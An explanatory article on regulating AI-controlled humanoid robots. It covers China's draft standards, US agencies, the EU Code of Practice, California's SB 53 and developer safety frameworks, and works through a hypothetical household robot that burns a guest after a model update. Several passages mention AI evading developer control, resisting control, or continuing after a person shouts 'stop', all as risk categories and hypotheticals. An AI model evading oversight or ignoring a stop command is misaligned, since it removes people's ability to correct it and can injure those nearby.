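China is preparing standards specifically for humanoid robots. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft guideline that the industry ministry opened for comment from 25 August to 23 September. The draft calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, including methods for grading what a robot can do and rules for ethics and safety. It would also standardise unique identifiers for robots, which could help investigators trace a faulty or hijacked machine. The draft is a plan for writing standards, so it doesn't yet show how strict they will be or which will be mandatory for companies.

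The United States seems to have no federal safety rule written for humanoid robots. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall of a dangerous household product, as the road safety agency does with cars, but it doesn't approve robots before they go on sale. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, relies on its general rules about machines and hazards.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, start from the model instead of the machine it might control. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for such models. Its safety chapter tells them to assess four risks in every case:

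- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Robotics isn't one of the four, but the Code also has a longer list of features that developers should consider as possible sources of risk, which includes the ability to control physical systems. Developers therefore have a reason to think about robots, but they don't have to pass a specific robot test.

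California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model could "materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve at least one of these kinds of conduct by the model:

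- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition doesn't mention robots, but it doesn't exclude them. An AI system that murdered 51 people would meet it whether it used humanoid robots or a chemical plant. If a bad update caused 100 household robots to scald their owners, there would be enough injuries, but a court might decide that they weren't a single incident, and accidental scalding isn't assault.

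The developers' own frameworks are similar. In the versions published in 2025, OpenAI's tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's covered weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and models that might resist control. Anthropic's set thresholds for weapons and AI research. None had a separate category for robotics, which was defensible while only a few thousand humanoid robots were at work. But general progress can make a model better at controlling robots, as it did with GPT-6 Astra, and none of these thresholds measures that ability.

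### A burn after a model update

Suppose a family in Lyon buys a household robot in spring 2027. One company built the robot, and another runs the general-purpose model that plans its movements from a data centre in California. In June, the second company updates the model. The next evening, the family asks the robot to clear the table. The old version would have waited for a guest to move, but the new one sends the robot straight past her with a pan of hot oil, and the oil spills on her arm.

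| Who | Had to check | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker, before the sale | The robot's risks, including misuse it could foresee | Whether the robot is machinery or an appliance |
| Independent body, before the sale | Any self-evolving safety function, if the robot is machinery | Whether a fixed neural network counts |
| Model company, before the update | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control | Any test of the new version in a robot |
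| Robot maker, after the update | Whether it has reason to believe the robot no longer complies | Whether it must test every new version |

The law didn't clearly require anyone to test the new model in this robot before it reached the family's kitchen. Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine after its sale, including a digital one, takes on the manufacturer's duties. A change counts only if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain new protective measures necessary. If the robot maker expected regular model updates, it planned this one, so the rule wouldn't apply. If the update came without warning, the model company might in theory become the robot's legal manufacturer, though it would presumably reply that it had changed only its own service and not the robot.

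The case against the robot maker is stronger under the clause about remote devices, assuming the robot counts as machinery. The maker could have programmed the robot not to carry hot liquids near people, whatever commands the model sent. It could also have insisted on keeping the old version of the model until it had tested the new one. But it couldn't have tested the new model before selling the robot, because that model didn't exist yet, and no list of forbidden actions will cover every way to hurt someone in a kitchen.

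A contract between the two companies could settle who tests each update. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its model supplier about information and technical access. However, the 2026 amendments don't include this requirement among the provisions that the Commission must carry over into the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act separately requires the model company to document its model's abilities and limits for businesses that build on it. The documentation would help the robot maker design its tests, but this requirement doesn't oblige anyone to run them.

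One burn is also far below SB 53's threshold of 50 people. But the law requires developers to report some smaller incidents, including loss of control of a frontier model that injures even one person. The model in Lyon was doing what the family had asked, so its developer would probably not have to report the burn. Not reporting it would be harder to justify if someone had shouted "stop" and the model had kept going.

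The guest's right to compensation is clearer than anyone's duty to test. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require an injured person to prove carelessness. The guest would have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her burn, but a court could presume one or both if the technology made proof excessively difficult. She could claim against the robot maker and possibly the model company. The two companies would then have to work out which was to blame. The robot's log might record only that it received a valid command and carried it out, while the record of why the command was sent would be on the model company's servers.
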